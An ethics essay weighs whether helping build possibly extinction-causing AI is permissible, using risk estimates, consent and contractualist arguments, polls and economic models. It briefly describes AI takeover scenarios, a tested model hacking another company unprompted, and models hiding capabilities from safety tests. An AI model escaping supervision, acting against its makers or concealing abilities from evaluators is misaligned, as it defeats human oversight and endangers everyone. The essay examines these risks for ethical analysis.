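# Working on a technology that might cause human extinction, and whether the employer changes the ethics

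## The question and the terms it needs

In applied ethics, the question is whether a person may help build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that could kill everyone, and whether the answer depends on which company builds it. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, according to a syndicated article that NDTV carried in September 2026. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models, and they have continued to develop them.

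Their employees speak more bluntly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Hubinger, who kept his job, was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest.

According to the account on NDTV, people in his position give three main reasons for carrying on. Some think the benefits outweigh the risk. Others hold that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. The rest expect a rival to build it anyway and would rather a responsible company did so first. Each reason is a moral argument as well as a motive, and the argument can be good or bad.

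### How AI might cause extinction

Most accounts of the danger concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. The fear is that someone will build one before anyone has solved alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend.

*Ex-Google engineer stops saving for retirement* (Geo News, 2026) summarises how Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a former Google engineer, thinks AI could cause human extinction. In his account, an AI system develops goals that conflict with human interests. It learns to operate without supervision, builds its own infrastructure, gathers resources and improves itself until people can no longer control it. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards in many different circumstances, and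 it need not involve feeling or malice. Almost any outcome is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, so very different goals could lead to the same conflict with people. Humans might die because they stood in the way, or as a side effect. Soares imagines an AI that exploits the Sun's energy on such a scale that the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Alignment can fail in two ways. An AI system may disobey its instructions, or it may obey instructions that its makers framed badly. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives weight to the argument that disobedience accounts for most of the danger, though he thinks bad instructions carry some catastrophic risk too. People could also use an obedient system as a weapon.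 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that a system only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very dangerous.

People have observed only the early links in this chain, and the later ones rest on reasoning about machines that nobody has built. In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling it to, as CBS News recounts. That system acted against its makers' intentions in the real world, but it is very far from one that runs its own power stations and defeats every human attempt to stop it. Hubinger himself calls the risk from current models low, as Financial Express reports in *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

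Two kinds of work bear on this danger. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Safety work aims to make AI systems less dangerous, whatever its effect on their capabilities. Hubinger's team, for example, tests models for deceptive behaviour. The two kinds of work overlap. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to behave dangerously, but also makes it a better product, which brings in money for the next model.

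### What the stated probabilities measure

Several insiders have put numbers on the risk. These numbers measure different things, but they look alike, and people often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

Hubinger's estimate is the most exact. He thinks it more than 10% likely that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability to the technology "destroying the entire future of the human species", and sets no time limit. That outcome is broader than extinction, since it would presumably include a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their future to machines.

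Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described an even more loosely defined outcome. In a July 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), he guessed that the chance that "this will go wrong" was "maybe 10% or 20%". By October the figure in circulation was 10 to 25%, for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as worded in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He does not say in any of these phrasings that everybody dies. A lasting worldwide dictatorship propped up by AI would surely count as things going really, really badly.

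Extinction is one of several ways for things to go badly, so its probability cannot be higher than the probability of the whole group. Amodei's 25% covers the whole group, so his estimate for extinction could consistently be anything up to 25%, including 2%. Hubinger gives extinction alone more than 10%, so he must give at least that much to the wider group of disasters.

All of these estimates are personal judgements. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, as an insurer can for house fires. Hubinger was giving his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Others don't give a usable number. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called himself an optimist about doom while saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high."

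Some observers suspect that the extinction warnings are a sales pitch. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that part of the September warnings might be public relations, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for the stock market. She also wondered why anyone would want to say such a thing, and said she would urge investors to stay away (Vesti.bg, *„Шансът ИИ да убие хора е над 10%*). If talk of extinction sold shares, one would expect plenty of it in Anthropic's share documents. The company did tell investors in October 2026 that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentions existential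 risk only briefly and plays the danger down. He thinks the company wants to sound as normal as it can (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Lawyers help write such documents, so this is only weak evidence against the marketing theory. The warnings are also older than the products. In 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

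Sincerity is no proof of accuracy, of course. People can honestly believe a number that is far too high.

### The case that the risk is close to zero

Many AI researchers think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, and some of them hold senior posts in the industry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this case with Richards and two other academics in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The paper accepts that such an extinction is possible. But one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and the paper argues that none of these fits AI as it stands. Humans supply AI with electricity, chips and cables, and without them it could not keep itself running. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and protect the people it depended on. It could do without them only after somebody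 had automated mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants from end to end. That would take a long time, and people could step in at every stage.

The argument is strong against stories in which everyone dies next year. It is weaker over longer periods because AI depends on people only "for now", in the essay's words. Businesses want to automate those industries and will do it if they can, so the dependence is temporary. Humanity is then protected only if people notice the warning signs and act on them. Someone who thinks competition will push companies to ignore the warnings has no reason to be reassured.

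Richards and colleagues also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. They suspect that most AI researchers privately consider extinction a remote prospect, and suggest that this is perhaps why they are still in the field. That may be true of most researchers, but it is not true of Hubinger and Carlsmith, who work at Anthropic even though they put the danger at 10% or more. Their estimates are also too high for the comparison with Pascal's wager, which concerns tiny chances. For scale, a player of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of being shot.

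If the sceptics are right, an AI job raises only the kinds of issues that other powerful technologies raise, including those Richards and colleagues name, such as surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects on workers. But for that to be true, the risk of extinction would have to be very close to zero. A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). At one in a billion, the figure is eight. Sceptics can fairly answer that nobody has a method for telling those two probabilities apart, so the calculation is of little use. The ethical dispute is therefore partly about how to act on numbers that no one can check. It is most pressing for people who, like Hubinger, think the chance is substantial and are deciding what to do about it.

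### Why extinction would be bad

Nearly everyone thinks it would be terrible if AI killed all living people, but philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad for reasons beyond those deaths.

On one view, human extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short. Another view also counts the loss of all the generations who would have lived and everything they would have done. The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills 100%. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is much greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing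 the last 1% would also prevent all future generations from existing. If eight billion people were to live in each of the next 10,000 centuries, 80 trillion future lives would be lost.

The views differ more sharply over a peaceful extinction, in which everyone freely decides to have no children. Jan Narveson, who counts only effects on people who exist or will exist, sees nothing wrong with this. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

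The choice of view changes how much a small risk from AI work matters. Someone who counts only the deaths can compare them with the lives AI might save through better medicine, and the two totals may be similar. If the 80 trillion future lives also count, cures for people alive today can hardly make up for even a slight increase in the chance of extinction. The Pascal's wager objection is also strongest here, because a large enough future can make almost any probability look decisive.

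### Three questions about one job

Suppose an engineer takes a job at a frontier AI company. One can ask whether she was permitted to take it, whether it was the best thing she could have done, and whether she deserves blame, and the answers can differ. A doctor who opens a cosmetic clinic when she could have run a field hospital has not done the best she could, but few people would say she has done wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has done something nobody should do, but no sensible person would blame him. Two engineers may do identical work on the same model, one believing after honest study that the risk is negligible and the other believing it is 10%. They share equally in whatever the work causes, but they may not be equally to blame for it.

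Carlsmith separates the first two questions in his own case. He expects that if he leaves Anthropic, the most likely reason will be that he could do better work elsewhere, not that working for a company developing advanced AI is unethical. He also observes that knowing a job has good results doesn't settle whether it is permissible to take it.

That last remark makes sense only if something besides results matters, and moral philosophers disagree about whether anything does. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong according to its expected results. Others believe in moral constraints, which are limits on what one may do to people even when breaking them would have better results. For example, a man might take $50 from the wallet of his rich flatmate, who will never miss it, and give it to a charity that feeds hungry children. A consequentialist weighs all the effects, including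 the damage to trust if the theft is discovered, and approves if the good outweighs the bad. A believer in constraints objects that the money was not his to give. Most people who accept constraints think they may be broken when enough is at stake, so the man could take his flatmate's car without asking to drive a dying child to hospital.

A consequentialist asks whether the world is better or safer with the engineer in the job than without her. In the simplest form of consequentialism, only the best available act is right, so two of the three questions become one. Someone who believes in constraints looks first at what she is helping to do to other people, and whether they have agreed to it.

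The employer-independence claim is that the ethical verdict on this work is largely the same whichever company one works for. The claim is mainly about whether the work is permissible, so a person can accept it and still think one company is a better place to work than another. It leaves open what the verdict is, so people who think all such work is wrong and people who think all of it is acceptable can both hold it. Refuting it would require a difference between companies large enough to make a job wrong at one and permissible at another.

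## The case that the work is wrong because it risks everyone's life without consent

For someone who believes in moral constraints, the most direct objection to the engineer's job is that it endangers people without their consent. The argument has four premises.

1. Work on frontier AI adds to the chance that AI kills everyone.
2. The people who would die have not agreed to that chance and cannot opt out of it.
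3. Nobody could compensate them, because extinction would leave no one to pay and no one to receive the money.
4. It is wrong to expose people to a serious chance of death without their agreement or any compensation, unless there is some special justification.

Without such a justification, the work wrongs everyone alive, even if the disaster never comes. None of the premises is about a particular company, so the argument counts against the job at any company where the work adds to the danger.

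In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to rise for a ship. The driver could save five minutes by jumping the gap, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. He asks his passengers whether he should, and they say no. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had no reliable estimate of the danger and didn't ask the people he was putting at risk. Far more lives were also at stake, though the model might do far more good than saving five minutes. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. He concludes that it is impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

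### Whether a risk can wrong people who come to no harm

OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and no catastrophe followed. An example in Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) suggests that this doesn't show Altman wronged nobody. An engineer lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing it, although there is a 50% chance that the bridge will fall. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would say that she did the right thing. A rule that judged her by the outcome would also have been useless to her when she had to decide.

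It is harder to say what the wrong consists of. According to Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012), Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a kind of harm, and Stephen Perry thinks it is not. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a toxin at work fall seriously ill. Perry argues that their bodies already determine which of them will. On his view, the 25% reflects other people's ignorance, and the risk does not harm a worker who stays well. Perry still believes that the exposure can violate that worker's rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health.

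In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that putting someone at risk wrongs her by reducing her autonomy, her control over her own life. Someone who hides traps in a wood leaves a walker with fewer safe paths, even if she never goes there or hears about the traps. A reviewer on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, doubts that this shows how an unnoticed risk reduces anyone's autonomy. The comparison also fits extinction poorly, because a danger that is the same everywhere doesn't take away any particular option.

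The argument can succeed even if this disagreement is never resolved. Suppose a man points a revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. He has wronged her even if the chamber is empty and she sleeps through it. We can be more confident of that judgement than of any theory offered to explain it.

### How much risk is too much

If every risk violated somebody's rights, nobody could cook with gas in a block of flats. Some chance of harm must be permissible, and Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small it has to be but left the problem unsolved. In the natural-rights tradition he was discussing, even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If no certain harm is too small to count, it is hard to find a principled reason for permitting a small chance of a large harm whenever its probability multiplied by its size falls below a fixed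 amount.

Nozick described three policies for risky acts. Society could forbid them, allow them if the risk-taker compensates whoever gets hurt, or require her to pay everyone she endangers, hurt or not. Compensating people afterwards is useless if everyone is dead. Nozick suggested that a person could get some benefit from a payment due on his death by selling the right to it while he was alive, but after an extinction no buyer would be alive to collect.

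A company could conceivably pay people beforehand, so the third premise claims slightly too much. If people would accept $1 for a one in a million chance of death, a company that added a one in a million chance of extinction would owe $8 billion, which the largest AI companies could raise. At the same rate, a 1% chance would cost $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion, which is more than half of what the world economy produces in a year. Many people would refuse $10,000 for a 1% chance of dying, and more would refuse if their children faced the same risk.

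Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to a risk, then looks for conditions that override the presumption. A greater benefit to someone else is not enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained more than the neighbours lost. But requiring that the person at risk receive the benefit is too strict, because she could then stop strangers from driving through her town. Hansson therefore considers systems in which people exchange risks and benefits. For example, a woman may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, while a man who does use them lives beside the factory that supplies her. Even a system like this can be unfair if everyone gains a little but an underclass bears nearly all the danger. He finally proposes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage",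 where "her" means the person at risk.

The risk of extinction falls on rich and poor alike, but the rewards of AI are much less evenly spread. An engineer with shares in her company may become a millionaire, while a farmer in Chad with no electricity runs the same risk and has so far received almost nothing. Under Hansson's rule, that arrangement is unacceptable, but a different one might be acceptable if the benefits reached the farmer and were large enough to outweigh the risk to her.

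### Each person's prospects, or the people who die

Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They usually compare complaints one person at a time, so small benefits to millions of people do not add up to outweigh one person's death. They disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will die.

Suppose a hundred million people take a vaccine against an illness that is painful but never fatal. Each avoids a week of misery but has a one in ten million chance of dying from the injection. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops the ex ante view, on which a person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand. The vaccine is a good bet for everyone, so nobody has a complaint. On the ex post view, complaints depend on who suffers in the end. About ten people will die, and sparing any one person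 a week of misery can't outweigh a death, so giving the vaccine appears to be wrong.

Most people would probably welcome the vaccine, so this result counts against the ex post view. But Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the ex ante view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge risks ex post. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why society owes anything to the victims of useful but risky practices. In the vaccine case, the ex ante view gives the ten who died no grounds for complaint, because the vaccine was a good bet for them too.

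The two views differ much less about extinction. With the vaccine, somebody will almost certainly die, though each person's chance of dying is tiny. With extinction, the chance that anybody dies is the same as each person's chance of dying, because AI kills either everyone or no one. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the probability that anybody suffers the harm therefore uses the same figure as an ex ante contractualist. Both then have to weigh that risk against the benefits for each person. At a 1% risk, a five-year-old with 75 years ahead of her loses nine months of expected life. To answer her complaint, a company would have to show that she can expect to gain at least as much, or that somebody else would have a stronger complaint if the work stopped.

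In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer proposes that complaints should shrink only in proportion to the objective chance of harm, not because people don't know whether harm will occur. A coin about to be tossed has an objective chance of landing heads, but a coin that has already landed under someone's hand is either heads or tails, even though an onlooker would give the same odds in both cases. Much of the uncertainty about AI is like uncertainty about the covered coin. Researchers may not know whether a training method produces a safe system, but facts about the method that they haven't discovered may already determine the answer. If so, on Steuwer's view, an engineer could not defend herself merely by saying she thought the risk was only 2%.

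### Eight thousand expected deaths

With eight billion people alive, an act that raises the probability of extinction by one in a million causes 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

One employee's share could be that large. If 5,000 people at a company together add half a percentage point to the risk, each adds an average of one in a million. An individual's real effect may be smaller, particularly if someone else would have done the same work.

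The calculation shows that a probability too small to notice in ordinary life can matter a great deal when it applies to everyone. It does not show that taking the job is like killing 8,000 people, because in 999,999 cases out of a million the act kills nobody. Expected deaths are a reliable guide when many similar events average out. Hansson's example is a seat belt law that cuts expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, so that about 100 more people survive each year. Humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no series of extinctions in which deaths could average 8,000. Häggström gives the figure serious weight, but he will not call a one in a million risk forbidden on that basis alone, because he thinks the calculation comes too close to Pascal's wager.

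The calculation also leaves out the lives that the work might save. By the same arithmetic, a safety researcher who lowers the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and any lives that AI saves through better medicine count too.

Expected deaths also don't settle what people may do to one another. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights. People who make the consent argument object that nobody asked those put at risk, and they need the figure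 of 8,000 only to show that the stakes are high.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other disasters. Häggström does not state his own figure, but he thinks the present risk is far above it. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, since 0.98 to the power of 35 is about 0.49. This would be true whether the releases came from one company or six. Nozick noticed the same problem with small risks in general. The total risk from many acts can be alarming even when each act adds too little to alarm anyone, and no single person is responsible for the total.

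### Driving to work and going out with a cold

The blogger Nicholas Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone endangers other people all the time. A driver may run somebody over, a chat may pass on the flu, and a child who plays outside might catch the disease that wipes out humanity. Nobody asks permission for these things, so Decker thinks it is hypocritical to condemn AI work because it might kill people. In his view, anyone who replies that the risk from AI is larger has already conceded the case to consequentialism.

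The objection defeats any version of the argument that forbids all risk. Häggström accepts this, noting that crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. But caring about the size of a risk does not make someone a consequentialist. A person can think that punching strangers is wrong and tapping them on the shoulder is fine, without believing that a punch is fine whenever it has good results. Steigleder draws the line by asking what people would lose under a general rule. They would lose too much freedom if everyone had to avoid trivial risks, and too much security if everyone could impose grave ones at will, so grave risks need a sufficient reason. Decker is right, though, that nobody has worked out exactly where the line falls.

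One difference between driving and building AI is that drivers endanger each other. Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to pool the normal risks of life, each accepting some danger from others in return for the freedom to impose as much on them. A nurse in Manila has no such bargain with the staff of OpenAI. But reciprocity is incomplete on the roads as well, because small children don't drive. Nozick observes that a child who dies has received no benefit comparable to what the risk-takers enjoyed. If strict reciprocity were necessary, it would be wrong to drive near small children.

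Traffic also benefits people who never drive, since they rely on ambulances and deliveries. Nozick notes that a railway or a mine may be as dangerous to a passer-by as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, and that a society might still allow the railway or mine because it is valuable enough. Shared benefit is a better defence of traffic than reciprocity, but AI companies can use it too. A model that helps discover a drug benefits patients who have never heard of the model. The comparison then depends on how large the benefits of AI are and who receives them, so appealing to shared benefit is not enough to answer Decker.

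The law treats driving and building advanced AI very differently. Drivers have to pass a test, carry insurance and obey limits set by elected governments. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that figures as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had called for federal action on AI, but that little had come of it. Companies test their own models, but Häggström thinks these tests cannot establish that a model is safe, because testers cannot try every situation and a clever enough model could hide what it can do. Testing is also a risk in itself, because the company has to run the model. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Still, governments could remove this difference between driving and AI by passing good laws, so it counts against the work as companies do it now, but not against building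 advanced AI under all possible rules.

The difference in scale matters most. Suppose a careful driver has a one in 200 chance of killing somebody else in her lifetime. An engineer who adds one in a million to the risk of extinction causes as many expected deaths as 1.6 million such drivers. Extinction would also leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas the survivors of a car crash can fix the road. Hansson reports that most proposed limits for a tolerable risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that hardly any are above one in 10,000. He adds that people's acceptance of these levels does not prove that they are acceptable. Hubinger's figure for extinction, more than 10%, is over a thousand times the one in 10,000 limit. If the true figure is one in a billion, as some sceptics might say, the risk from AI is well below all these limits and Decker's comparison with ordinary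 life is fair.

The appeal to scale is weaker against a single employee, because Hubinger's figure is for AI as a whole. If the engineer adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the extra danger to any one person is within the usual limits, and she can say that she seriously wrongs no individual. Her critics will reply that she imposes that risk on eight billion people at once, as part of a joint project whose total risk is far over the limit.

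### Consent through government

Asking eight billion people one by one would be hopeless, because somebody would always refuse. Hansson thinks that individual vetoes would bring society to a standstill, since one neighbour would forbid another to drive and would herself be forbidden to heat her house with coal. Individual consent works in medicine because a patient who turns down an operation doesn't prevent anyone else from having it. Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for projects that affect whole societies. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw nothing like that in 2025.

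Decker believes that everyone now alive would, if asked, accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, which he hopes advanced AI could provide. He may be right about many people. But guessing at someone's consent is normally enough only when there is no way to ask them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely say yes, but if the patient is awake, the surgeon has to ask.

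A democratic government can license a project, set a limit on the risk, make the company prove that it meets the limit, and withdraw the licence if it doesn't. Countries authorise nuclear power stations in roughly this way, even when some neighbours object. If well-informed voters chose to build superintelligence on such terms, the second premise would be much weaker in their country.

The work has some democratic backing in the United States, but not much. Voters elected Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, and one could argue that the country made its choice when its government decided to leave companies alone. But 67% of American adults disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers who wrote about Jacob Coxon's resignation in the Indian Express, also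 point out that companies make many of the most important decisions internally, where citizens can't see or influence them.

Even an ideal American election would give no vote to the 96% of humanity who live elsewhere. An international agreement would come closer to the consent of everyone at risk. But there may be risks that no majority is entitled to accept on behalf of the people it outvotes. If 60% of voters accepted a 10% chance of extinction, they would also be risking the lives of the other 40%. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an international obligation to regulate AI on the right to life, which it treats as the source of all other human rights. That right normally binds a person's own government as well as companies.

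### What polls show about consent

Opinion polls can suggest whether people would agree to the risk, but answering a poll is not the same as giving consent. In 2025 Häggström believed that polls pointed to a "silent majority" in the West for putting the brakes on the race to superintelligence. He cited a February 2025 Time article reporting that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did. Pollsters in the United States asked more detailed questions in the autumn of 2026.

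The polling firm Data for Progress asked most directly about superintelligence. It told more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. However, the bill covers systems that can resist human attempts to shut them down, which few people would want, so the answers don't show what voters would think of a superintelligence they expected to obey. The firm also asked about the pause and the ban together, so respondents couldn't support only one.

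Support for a halt was lower in polls that asked about it differently. A Public First poll for Politico found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% to continue it, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University offered a slowdown as well as a pause, and 47% chose the slowdown, 30% the pause, 14% the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

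Competition with China is a large part of why people don't want to stop AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States must develop it faster than China, and they also hoped for medical breakthroughs. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite, The Straits Times reports.

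Hardly any of these results suggest that the public has agreed to what the companies are doing now. In the Quinnipiac poll, 19% were content with the current pace or wanted a faster one. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, that figure was 35%, while 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yet most Americans do not reject AI outright, so they might well support a slower and better regulated version of the same work. None of these pollsters asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits, which is what their consent would have to cover. All of the autumn polls were of Americans, who are about one in 25 of the people at risk.

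## The case that the benefits justify the risk

The consent argument leaves room for a special justification, and people who want to build superintelligence think its benefits provide one. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to draw attention to the dangers of AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a safe superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It could also protect people from other dangers, for example by countering new biological weapons or helping governments to avoid wars.

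Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play survives, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The surgery could kill the patient tomorrow, but the disease will probably kill him within months, and a successful operation would give him many more years.

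Decker goes further and calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He thinks advanced AI is the only plausible way to escape death, so he would accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI entirely. One of his readers replied that if the people alive now are what matters, changing when they die matters a great deal. The reader is right, since a child who dies at five instead of 80 loses 75 years. The case for building AI also depends on this point, because a cure for ageing would be worth little if the timing of death didn't matter. Comparing years of life is therefore better than counting deaths.

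### Forty years or four hundred

Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, and another 400 if somebody builds it safely. If it goes wrong, she dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, building superintelligence gives her an expected (1 − x) × 400 years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 90%, so if she cares only about how many years she can expect to live, she should accept any risk below that.

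Her limit is always one minus the ratio of the years she expects to live without superintelligence to the years she expects to live with it. Bostrom does the same calculation with 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and gets a limit of 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the woman's 40, her limit would still be 33%, about three times the risk that Hubinger thinks AI poses in the next decade.

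These limits depend on strong assumptions. The woman has to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. Success is certain to give her the extra years, and she values the last of them as much as the next one. She doesn't care what happens to anyone else, including people born after her. Bostrom assumes much the same in his simplest model, but he later relaxes several of these assumptions and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

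### How much risk wealth is worth

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by a fraction g, and has a probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep running it until

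v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, c.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss equivalent to 6% of consumption (1% × 6), so it is worth having. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when the ratio reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is already 12% and they should never start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

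The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. When γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

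In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, on the day they adopt the AI. The highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the total well-being people can expect. This is the woman's calculation with well-being in place of years. Jones finds these limits:

| How fast extra money loses its value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
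|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 7% when γ is 2. An average American already has a well-being of 6 on a scale that cannot go above 7, so unlimited wealth would add one unit, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that benefit anyway, which lowers the limit to one in 14.

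Halving the death rate raises the limit much more, because in the model an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as extra money does. So unless γ is close to 1, the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medicine. Jones adds that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits.

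### Building now or building later

These limits all compare building superintelligence with never building it. But people could also build it later, when it might be safer. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden extended the model to allow for pauses. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code, after which a pause was the best option in the model in some cases.

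About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year means 62 million more deaths. But every percentage point that researchers take off the risk of extinction during that year saves about 82 million expected lives. On this rough calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

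This calculation counts only people alive now and treats a 90-year-old's death as equal to a child's. It assumes that delay has no side effects and that superintelligence would immediately end nearly all deaths. The second assumption favors building, since new treatments take time to reach people. The exact threshold is lower than 0.75 points, partly because some people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the disaster. If the risk starts at 20%, this lowers the threshold to about 0.6 points.

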